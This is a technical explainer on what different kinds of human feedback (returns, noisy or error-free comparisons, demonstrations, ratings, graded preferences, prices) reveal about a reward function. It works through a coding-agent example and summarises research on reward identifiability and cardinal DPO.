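Shaping gives some of the later reward early. With $\Phi = 10$ for "tests passed" and 0 elsewhere, passing the tests earns $-1 + 9 = 8$ and submitting afterwards earns 0. The return is still 8, so a developer who sees only returns can't tell whether the designers care about passing tests or about submitting programs that have passed. Over any full run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting situation, so if $\Phi$ has the same value $k$ in every starting situation, all returns fall by $k$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping does not change which policies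 are best in any environment.

**Redistribution over next states.** When an action can have several results, this change moves reward between them but keeps the average. If $\tau(s,a)$ stands for the probabilities of the next situation, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}[R'(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}[R(s,a,S')]$$

For example, the tests could earn 0 when they pass and −4 when they fail, which still averages −1.

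**Positive scaling.** This multiplies every reward by the same positive number, $R' = cR$.

**Masking** changes the rewards of some steps arbitrarily. These steps may be impossible in the environment or merely unreachable, meaning no run from a permitted start includes them. In the example, the agent never submits a program that has failed its tests, so nothing in its runs depends on the reward for doing so.

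### What each source leaves undetermined

The table below gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data. A fragment is any stretch of a run, including a single step or no steps.

| Source of feedback | What it leaves undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Exact returns of full runs | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at the start; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
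| Comparisons of fragments with Boltzmann noise | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of full runs with Boltzmann noise | Shaping with one value of $\Phi$ for all starts; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Not always |
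| Error-free comparisons of full runs | At least shaping with one value of $\Phi$ for all starts, positive scaling and the rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over full runs | Shaping with one value of $\Phi$ for all starts; positive scaling; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Any shaping; redistribution over next states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
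| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every situation the demonstrator visits | Yes |

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the average return from taking the action and then acting optimally. In the example, $Q$ is 5.75 for testing and 4 for submitting at once, so with $\beta = 1$ the demonstrator tests 85% of the time. The developer can work out from this rate that the gap between the two values is 1.75. An optimal demonstrator tests every time, which reveals only that the gap is positive. The result for optimal demonstrations also assumes that when several actions tie for best, the demonstrator takes each of them some of the time. Without this assumption, a reward of zero for everything would fit any demonstration.

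Comparisons of full runs with Boltzmann noise reveal more. The developer learns that a run in which the tests pass is worth 4 more than submitting at once, and a run in which they fail is worth 5 less. The developer can calculate the demonstrator's gap from these two values, since $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 5 = 1.75$, but can't recover the values from the gap alone, because many pairs of numbers have the same weighted average.

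Fragments reveal even more, because the evaluator can compare a single step with doing nothing, which has a return of 0. If $P$ is the probability of preferring the step, its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an evaluator who prefers running the tests to doing nothing 27% of the time gives that step a reward of −1. People may not be able to answer such questions consistently. Skalse and colleagues point out that this result depends on allowing very flexible comparisons.

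Researchers don't yet know every change to the reward that leaves error-free comparisons of full runs the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that the changes in the table have this effect, and noted that in some environments other changes do too.

### Why mistakes can be informative

Comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less of the reward undetermined than error-free comparisons do, because the error rate depends on how far apart the two options are in reward. An error-free evaluator's choices show only which option has the higher reward, not the size of the gap.

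Suppose the developer doesn't know whether submitting after a pass is worth 10 or 6. If it is worth 6, a run in which the tests pass has a return of 4.4 instead of 8. In either case, an error-free evaluator would rank this run first, submitting at once second, and the run with failed tests last. The order of shorter fragments is also the same, so comparing them doesn't help. But the best policy changes. With a value of 6, testing has an average return of $0.75 \times 4.4 - 0.25 \times 1 = 3.05$, so the agent should submit at once for a return of 4. Error-free comparisons therefore can't tell the developer which policy is better, however many are collected.

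With Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, the evaluator prefers the run with passed tests to submitting at once 98% of the time if the value is 10, but only 60% of the time if it is 6. The developer can therefore tell which value is correct after enough repeated comparisons.

An error-free evaluator can also reveal whether the value is 10 or 6 if the developer asks about lotteries. The developer asks whether the evaluator would rather submit at once or take a gamble that gives the run with passed tests with probability $q$ and the run with failed tests otherwise. The evaluator is indifferent at $q = 5/9$ if the value is 10, and at about 0.93 if it is 6. Running the tests is such a gamble, with $q = 0.75$.

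For a single comparison, neither the error-free kind nor the noisy kind contains the other. The error-free comparison has the same row for a value of 10 as for a value of 6, and garbling can't turn identical rows into the different rows of the noisy comparison. Garbling the noisy comparison can't produce the error-free one either, because under Boltzmann noise every answer has some probability under every reward function, whereas an error-free answer can be certain under one reward function and impossible under another. This remains true for any finite number of repetitions, and the developer can recover the error-free answer from the noisy ones only in the limit.

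By Blackwell's theorem, each must therefore be better for some decision. If the developer only wants to know which of two runs is better, the error-free comparison is preferable. Now suppose the developer has to choose the agent's policy, and the values 10 and 6 are equally likely. Without feedback, testing is the better choice and earns 4.40 on average. An error-free comparison does not raise this average, but one noisy comparison can. The evaluator may mistakenly prefer submitting at once to the run with passed tests, and this is 22 times as likely when the value is 6 as when it is 10. If the developer switches to submitting at once whenever this happens, the average rises to about 4.57.

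Estimating the reward gap between two options from the evaluator's error rate takes far more data when the gap is large. With $\beta = 1$, estimating a gap of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons of the same pair. A gap of 4 takes about 5,700, and a gap of 10 takes 2.2 million, because the evaluator then makes a mistake only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The developer can reduce the 2.2 million to about 24,000 by adding four intermediate options, two units apart, and measuring each small gap separately.

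*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) raises this problem for language models. Evaluators would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, although the second improvement matters far more. Preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, so developers can't observe error rates for individual pairs and have to infer them by fitting a reward model to many pairs. The estimated difference in reward between two answers then depends on how well the model generalises.

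### How the result depends on the noise

Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If an evaluator makes mistakes 10% of the time regardless of the gap in reward between two options, even unlimited data can't distinguish a gap of 0.4 from a gap of 4, because the evaluator picks the better option 90% of the time in both cases. The developer can recover the error-free answer by majority vote, but learns nothing more.

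Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, studied how an evaluator's errors affect what can be learned when improving a design by comparing slightly different versions of it. If the evaluator makes no errors, or is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, the comparisons are guaranteed to reveal only the order of the versions. Their proof uses the functions $z$ and $2z$, which rank all points identically, so no method that uses error-free comparisons can tell whether the slope is 1 or 2. If the error rate varies smoothly with the difference in value between the two versions, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons also carry information about the slope.

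To use this information fully, the developer has to know how error rates relate to reward gaps. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so if $\beta$ is unknown, the developer learns rewards only up to positive scaling. That scaling doesn't change which policy is best. Not knowing the shape of the curve that relates error rates to gaps is a bigger problem. In the coding example, the gaps between the three runs are 4, 5 and 9 if submitting after a pass is worth 10, and 0.4, 5 and 5.4 if it is worth 6. The gaps come in the same order, so either set could produce the same three error rates under a suitable curve. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing options that are very close together, where any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so they can recover the reward's slope in every direction up to one common factor.

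They also proved that, for a design with $d$ adjustable parameters, the number of comparisons this takes grows in proportion to $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, or $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ under stronger smoothness assumptions. Halving the allowed error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, or 8 times as many under the stronger assumptions. With an error-free evaluator, the number needed to find the direction of steepest improvement grows only as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. An error-free evaluator is therefore much better for finding that direction, even though noisy comparisons also carry information about how steep the slope is.

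When the developer wants to maximise an average over different people, even the direction of improvement depends on the sizes of the gaps. Suppose a change to a program is worth 3 to one user and −1 to another, or else 1 to the first and −3 to the second. The change is good on average in the first case and bad in the second, but users who make no errors choose the same way in both. Chen and colleagues use a pair like this to prove that error-free comparisons may not reveal even the direction of improvement. With Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, the users would choose the change 61% of the time in the first case and 39% in the second, which does reveal the direction. Choice rates do this reliably only when the change makes a small difference to each user. If a change is worth 10 to one user and −2 to each of two others, its average value is 2, but the three users together choose it only 41%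 of the time.

Noise can also vary from answer to answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a mean reward and its own spread, and proves that comparisons alone can't identify both. For example, doubling all the means and spreads doesn't change the probability that one answer beats another. The paper proposes also asking how often an answer's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If the reward follows a bell curve and exceeds 0 about 84% of the time and 2 half the time, its mean and spread must both be 2.

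What comparisons reveal also depends on which pairs evaluators compare. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model fixes rewards up to a single additive constant only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. If evaluators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the developer can add any constant to the reward of every poem without changing the fit. The reward model can still pick the best poem, but the data doesn't show whether that poem is better than a program.

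### Combining sources

Two sources of feedback may each separate reward functions that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues proved that if neither source is at least as fine as the other, the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. If source $X$ is not at least as fine as source $Y$, some pair of reward functions looks the same in $X$ but different in $Y$. Adding $Y$ to $X$ separates this pair, and the same argument works with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged.

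Exact returns and exact $Q$-values are an example. Suppose an evaluator reports $Q$-values of 5.75 for testing, 4 for submitting at once, 10 for submitting after a pass and 0 for discarding after a fail. The developer can work out that running the tests earns −1 on average, but not how this divides between passing and failing. From returns of 8, 4 and −1, the developer can't tell how the 8 divides between passing the tests and submitting afterwards. With both, the developer can work out every reward. Submitting after a pass earns 10, so the tests must earn $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$ when they pass. Since they earn −1 on average, they must also earn −1 when they fail.

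Variety in feedback usually helps the developer less than this argument suggests. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment. For example, unlimited comparisons of full runs with Boltzmann noise already determine everything that unlimited Boltzmann-rational demonstrations could show. With limited data, adding the demonstrations may still help the developer learn the same information sooner.

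### Using the reward in a new environment

Developers often learn a reward function in one environment and use it in another, for example when they train a robot in simulation. A change to the reward function that was harmless in the first environment may be harmful in the second.

Suppose the agent moves to a harder project, where only half of its drafts pass the tests. With the designers' rewards, testing now earns $-1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 3.5$ on average, so the agent should submit at once. But the developer learned the reward from demonstrations on the old project, which don't determine how the reward for testing depends on whether the tests pass. The learned reward might be −12 when they pass and 32 when they fail. On the old project these average $0.75 \times (-12) + 0.25 \times 32 = -1$, which matches the designers' reward for testing. On the new project they average 10, and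 an agent with this reward would always run the tests. Rewards of 8 and −28 fit the demonstrations equally well but average −10 on the new project.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any intended reward function, there is a redistributed one that looks identical in the old environment but has any chosen average for each situation and action in the new one, wherever the probabilities of the next situation differ. They did this by solving two linear equations for each situation and action, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different lists of probabilities can't be multiples of each other.

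The theorem applies to any source that the developer could compute from $Q$-values, including all the demonstrations in the table. It doesn't apply to comparisons of full runs with Boltzmann noise. If the reward for passing the tests were −12, the run in which they pass would have a return of −3 instead of 8, and the comparisons would reveal the difference. These comparisons don't determine shaping, which is harmless in any environment with the same discount factor, or the rewards of steps that were unreachable in training. If the new environment leads the agent into situations it could never have reached before, comparisons of full runs guarantee nothing about them. Comparisons of fragments with Boltzmann noise also determine the rewards of steps that were possible but unreachable, and leave only the rewards of steps that were impossible in the old environment undetermined.

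The theorem also relies on rewards that can depend on the next situation. If the developer assumes that running the tests earns the same reward whatever the result, redistribution is impossible and exact $Q$-values identify the reward function. But this assumption doesn't make demonstrations safe to transfer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, in this case, expert behaviour still leaves a number $\Phi(s)$ undetermined for each situation. In the coding example, the developer could learn a reward of 5.75 for running the tests and 0 for submitting after a pass. These rewards fit the old demonstrations perfectly, but testing would earn 5.75 even when half the drafts fail, so the agent would still make the wrong choice on the new project.

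Demonstrations from several environments help identify the intended reward. If the developer knows the other rewards and sees Boltzmann-rational demonstrations on both projects, the rewards $x$ for passing and $y$ for failing must satisfy $0.75x + 0.25y = -1$ and $0.5x + 0.5y = -1$, so $x = y = -1$. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit a 2021 paper by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with showing that using several environments reduces ambiguity.

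### How much the ambiguity costs

The test of whether a source suffices has only two outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it can't distinguish a serious failure from a negligible one, and that it is hard to apply except in simple cases. They propose measuring the loss instead. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of reward functions that fit the feedback, and let $L(R,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if $R$ is the intended reward function. The uninformativeness of the feedback for this use is

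$$\min_x\ \max_{R\in\mathcal{F}}\ L(R,x)$$

This is the worst loss the developer might suffer after making the safest choice. Finer groups never increase it, because they contain fewer reward functions that could be the worst case.

In the coding example, suppose the developer has only error-free comparisons and knows that every return is between 0 and 1. Testing could be better than submitting at once by up to 0.75, if only the run with passed tests is worth anything. It could also be worse by up to 0.25, if submitting at once is just as good as submitting after a pass. Testing with probability 0.75 minimizes the worst-case loss, which is then $0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 0.19. If the tests passed 99% of the time, the smallest achievable worst-case loss would be about 0.01. The comparisons fail the criterion of Skalse and colleagues in both cases, but the failure matters much less in the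 second because the possible loss is so small.

Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they don't assume any probabilities over reward functions. A developer with a reasonable prior might find this too cautious. Their measure also applies to a finite set of feedback, where each item rules out some reward functions. For example, one error-free comparison rules out every reward function that ranks the two runs the other way. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their own results describe unlimited data and don't show which source is best for a dataset of a given size. Lazzati and Metelli's measure partly addresses this limitation. Both frameworks assume that the developer correctly models how the evaluator produces the feedback.

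### More than one objective

So far, the designers have had a single reward function. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) suppose instead that the evaluator has several, such as one for speed and one for readability. When comparing two runs, the evaluator can prefer either one, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect.

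In their model, the probability of a preference depends on the sum of the gaps across the objectives, and the evaluator is more likely to answer "incomparable" the more those gaps differ. Suppose one program beats another by 3 on speed and loses by 1 on readability. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that adds up the objectives would treat this the same as a win by 1 on both. The extra label lets the developer tell these cases apart, because the evaluator will say "incomparable" more often when the objectives conflict.

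Drago and colleagues proved that the developer can identify the sum of the objectives if rewards are linear in known features and the comparisons are unlimited and sufficiently varied. The conflict between the objectives is harder to recover. Its scale remains unknown, and with two objectives, the developer also can't tell which is which, since a gap of 3 on speed and −1 on readability has the same sum and spread as −1 and 3. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data, because rotating the conflicting parts of the gaps doesn't change any sum or spread.

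Despite these ambiguities, the developer can still find the best policy for the sum. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. But a developer who asks for more speed may get more readability instead. To find out which learned objective is speed, the developer could time two programs that the learned objectives rank in opposite order.

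## Does a rating contain more than a comparison?

It seems obvious that ratings contain comparisons, because anyone with scores for two programs can see which score is higher. With a perfect evaluator, this would be true. Suppose the evaluator knows how much more program $A$ is worth than program $B$, and can report this difference $d$ in any of three forms:

| Report | Rule | If $d = 0.4$ | If $d = 3$ |
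|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | Give $d$ | 0.4 | 3 |
| Graded preference | "Much better" above 2, "slightly better" up to 2 | $A$ is slightly better | $A$ is much better |
| Bare choice | Name the better program | $A$ | $A$ |

A developer who knows the exact difference between two scores can derive the graded preference from it, and the bare choice from the graded preference. The developer can't work backward, since "much better" could mean a gap of 3 or 30.

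The chain can also survive errors. If the evaluator's impression of the difference is wrong by some random amount, the same rules still connect reports of that impression, its grade and its sign. The rules fail if the impression depends on which report the developer asks for. Rounding also breaks the chain. If an evaluator with perfect judgement gives whole-number scores, programs worth 6.3 and 6.4 both get a 6, and the developer can't tell from the scores that the evaluator would have chosen the second.

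### When people compare better than they rate

Suppose program $A$ is either one unit better than program $B$ or one unit worse, with equal probability. An evaluator who compares them directly is right 80% of the time. When the same evaluator rates them separately, the gap between the ratings equals the true gap plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2.

The rating gap has the right sign only 69% of the time. No rule can get better accuracy from one pair of ratings, and the direct comparison is right 80% of the time, so the ratings don't contain the comparison. However, a gap of $x$ in favour of $A$ is $e^{x/2}$ times as likely when $A$ is better as when $B$ is better, while a direct choice of $A$ is only 4 times as likely. The rating gap is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison when it exceeds $2\log 4$, or about 2.8, in either direction, which happens for about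 22% of pairs. No garbling of the comparison can produce evidence that strong, so the comparison doesn't contain the ratings either.

Whether the comparison or the rating gap is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose the developer currently uses $B$, gains 1 by switching to a better program and loses 1 by switching to a worse one. The comparison is then worth 0.30 per pair and the rating gap 0.19. If the developer instead loses 5 by switching to a worse program, the comparison is worth nothing, because a developer with only the comparison should never switch. The rating gap is still worth about 0.02, because the developer can switch when the gap exceeds 3.2.

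Collecting more ratings would again give a developer all the information in a direct comparison. The average of three independent rating gaps has the right sign 81% of the time, and the developer could reproduce the direct comparison exactly by reversing that sign about 1% of the time.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured how much worse people's ratings can be than direct comparisons. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

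| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in comparisons derived from numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
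| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The search results and taglines had no right answers, so those rows show how often workers disagreed with each other. Direct comparisons did better on every task. Some of the time saved probably comes from pairing the questions, which leaves fewer answers to give. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by rating each one and then subtracting one rating from the other.

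A developer may still want the sizes of the differences, and a single comparison gives at most one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore also asked how well each method estimates the true values of $d$ items from $n$ answers. With ratings, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the rating noise. With comparisons, it is proportional to $d\sigma_o^2/n$, where $\sigma_o$ is the comparison noise. Comparisons thus give the smaller error if their noise is low enough, and the threshold doesn't depend on the number of items or answers. The proof doesn't establish where the threshold is, because its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) confirms that the two errors scale the same way and leaves the exact threshold to future work.

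The practical advice is to collect a few comparisons and a few numerical answers on items with known values, and measure the noise in each. On three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from five workers who gave comparisons and five who gave numbers, after rescaling so that values ran from −1 to 1. For the distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with numbers. For the piano notes it was 0.444 and 0.508, and for the spelling mistakes 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons gave better estimates of the values themselves on two of the three tasks, although the difference for the notes is small compared with the variation between runs. These were untrained workers estimating physical quantities, so the results may not carry over to programmers reviewing code.

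### One medical correction against two style improvements

The evidence so far favours comparisons when ratings are noisy. But Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that even error-free comparisons leave out how much better one answer is than another, which developers need to know. In their example, model $A$ corrects a dangerous error in one medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while model $B$ makes small style improvements to two other answers, worth 0.2 each. Model $B$ wins on two of the three prompts, but $A$ is far better overall.

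Their theorem states that no algorithm can always pick the most preferred model, whatever the models and preferences, from error-free choices between two answers to the same prompt, however many choices it has. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with the first model better on prompt 1 and the second better on prompt 2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model, while another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their evaluators produce identical data. The algorithm must then return the same model to both developers, and one of them gets the model it likes less.

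Error-free comparisons are ambiguous here too, even though no gamble is involved. The trade-off arises because one model has to answer every prompt. If a developer could train a model to give the best answer to every prompt, knowing which answer to each prompt is better would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether these trade-offs occur in training by tracking 100 validation examples during one run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

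The theorem also depends on what evaluators compare. If an evaluator chooses between the medical correction and both style improvements together, that choice is still ordinal feedback, and it settles which model is better. But comparing real models this way is slow because they differ on many thousands of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest it could take a labeller weeks to decide between two chatbots.

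Their alternative is to ask how large each improvement is, on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt. They prove that two reward functions rank all models identically exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x),\qquad a>0$$

for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The number $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt because every model has to answer the same prompts. The developer therefore needs only the gaps between answers to the same prompt, but all of them in the same unit. Scores from 1 to 5 don't guarantee this, because the step from 1 to 2 may be worth more than the step from 4 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum use money, so that an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1. They prove that a reward model fitted to such prices leads to the most preferred model if the data covers every pair of answers, the prices are accurate and the value of money is linear.

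### Direct preference optimisation and its cardinal variant

To train on prices, Whitfill and Slocum modified direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning for language models, which is a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward function $r$ is

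$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. It cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers. Every policy therefore implies a reward gap between a preferred answer $y'$ and a rejected answer $y$:

$$g = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

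DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to minimise $-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$ over all the comparisons. If $\lambda = 0.1$, a gap of 1 means that the odds of the preferred answer over the other have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Raising the probability of each token in a 200-token preferred answer by only about 5% has the same effect.

The cardinal variant replaces DPO's loss with $(g - w)^2$, where $g$ is the pair's current gap and $w$ is the price that the labeller put on the improvement. If two pairs have the same gap, DPO pushes equally hard to widen both, even if one improvement corrects a drug dose and the other corrects a comma. The cardinal variant moves each gap towards its price, so it widens the gap to 6 for a pair priced at 6 but only to 0.1 for a pair priced at 0.1. If a gap overshoots its price, the loss pushes it back down.

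### Results with willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, to judge over 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, a labeller marked the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it over the other. For some labels, they instead priced the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported that stating a price took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. In one pair with a high price, 6.34 after normalisation, one answer was a proper list of data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error code. In a pair priced at 0.13, both answers explained the nuclear family accurately, but one was more formal.

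The main results with these labellers were:

| Test | DPO | Cardinal variant |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model that the labeller prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the labeller's preferred answer on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
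| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row tests the theorem most directly, but it involves no language-model training. The researchers took two models that differed on three prompts and used each method to choose a mixture of them. They then checked whether the model that got more weight was one the labeller preferred overall. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the cardinal variant picked a preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%. A labeller who has just put prices on three improvements may also add up those prices when choosing between the models, so the test partly measures whether labellers are consistent.

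In a separate simulation, a reward model stood in for the labellers and supplied the exact difference in reward between responses. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO and with the cardinal variant. The cardinal variant reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and its policy was better after 2,000 steps than DPO's after more than 14,000. This shows how useful exact differences would be, but it is little evidence about the prices human labellers give, because the simulated labels had no errors.

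The other rows come from training Mistral-7B on the human labels, and they are much weaker evidence. On held-out pairs, both methods favour the preferred answer only slightly more than half the time. The results also depend heavily on the penalty $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the cardinal variant reaches 65% and DPO 50%, while with $\lambda = 0.25$ both are at 34%, well below chance. On Arena-Hard, both models lose over 94% of the time, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference between them. The worse result on style is to be expected if labellers put low prices on style, although a developer who cares about style would count it as a loss.

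These experiments also don't show how large the advantage would be for today's much larger models. A more capable model may be able to correct the medical answer and polish the other two, leaving fewer trade-offs to settle with ratings, though a developer still has to decide which failures to work on first.

The labellers stated prices but never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were broadly similar. Overstating every price by the same factor would do no harm, because scaling all rewards leaves the best model unchanged, but overstating some kinds of improvement more than others would be more serious. A freelancer who will never take a medicine may also price a correct dose far below its value to a patient. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged, so even which response people prefer is often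 uncertain.

### Recovering strength from choices

Real evaluators make mistakes, and under Boltzmann noise their error rates reveal the sizes of the gaps. The theorem assumes error-free data, so it doesn't rule this out. But large gaps take many choices to estimate, about 5,700 for a gap of 4 with $\beta = 1$. With the noisy ratings from the earlier example, 400 pairs would be enough for the same precision, whatever the size of the gap.

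*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) turns this reply into a general method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the feedback consists of comparisons. Its procedure lets any reinforcement-learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards learn from comparisons instead. The procedure keeps one fixed reference run and a list of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new run, the procedure checks whether all the functions on the list give roughly the same reward gap between that run and the reference. If they do, it returns that gap without a new comparison. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the two runs many times, and the procedure converts the choice rate into a reward gap and removes the functions that don't fit.

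Wang and colleagues proved that the algorithm then needs no more runs in the environment than it would with real rewards. The number of questions the evaluator must answer depends on the complexity of the reward functions and grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that relates gaps to choice probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry curve with $\beta = 1$, $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if no gap exceeds 1, but nearly 500 million if gaps can reach 10. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could avoid some of this growth.

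The method also requires a known curve, because different curves can fit the same choice rates but imply different gaps. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the best action depends on which of two such curves is used.

Whitfill and Slocum dispute that the Bradley-Terry curve fits human judgements. They cite the distribution of prices in their data, in addition to the near-unanimous choices and lack of repeated comparisons covered in the previous section. The distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution that they say the model implies. This difference is weak evidence because Bradley-Terry makes an assumption about errors in judging a given pair, whereas the spread of prices across a dataset also depends on which pairs it contains. A dataset of nearly identical answers would have a sharp peak at zero even if the model were right. A better test would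 have many people judge the same pairs.

A developer who doubts the curve can therefore ask for strength directly, or look for some other evidence of it.

### Graded preferences

Grades such as "slightly better" fall between a simple choice and a numerical measure of how much better one response is. Developers have guessed how much each grade should count in training. Llama 2's developers required a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, with margins such as 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2 project instead gave stronger preferences up to three times as much weight in the loss.

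Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data. In their model, the evaluator's impression of the gap is the true gap plus an error from a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), and the grade depends on where that impression falls among the boundaries. Suppose the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones below zero, and an impression above 3 is graded "significantly better". The evaluator gives that grade 27% of the time if the true gap is 2, and 73% of the time if it is 4. A choice between the two answers depends only on the sign of the impression, so it follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ and favours the better answer 88% of the time at a gap of 2 and 98% at a gap of 4. The grades therefore separate the two gaps much more clearly than choices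 do.

The researchers trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with seven grades, and tested each on two benchmarks. The best version of their method had a higher overall score than all three rules of thumb in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Every method used the grades, so the comparison shows only that learned boundaries are sometimes better than guessed ones.

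Afsharrad and colleagues made one comparison between a reward model trained on grades and one trained only on choices. On the RewardBench benchmark, the model trained on grades ranked 282 pairs wrongly, while the model trained on choices ranked 433 wrongly. They also report that the average reward gap in the wrong direction fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. That figure is harder to interpret because each reward model has its own scale. Dividing every reward by 8 would shrink the wrong gaps by about as much without correcting any errors. The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, but this result comes from one language model and one dataset.

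In another test, the researchers shifted the grades in the training data by one level. Even with every label shifted, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. This may be because the benchmark only checks which answer gets the higher score. A reward model could score the better answer higher in every pair and still be wrong about which improvements matter most.

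### Response times

People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. A developer can record how long each choice takes without giving raters extra work. The choice and the time together are at least as informative as the choice alone, because the developer can always discard the time.

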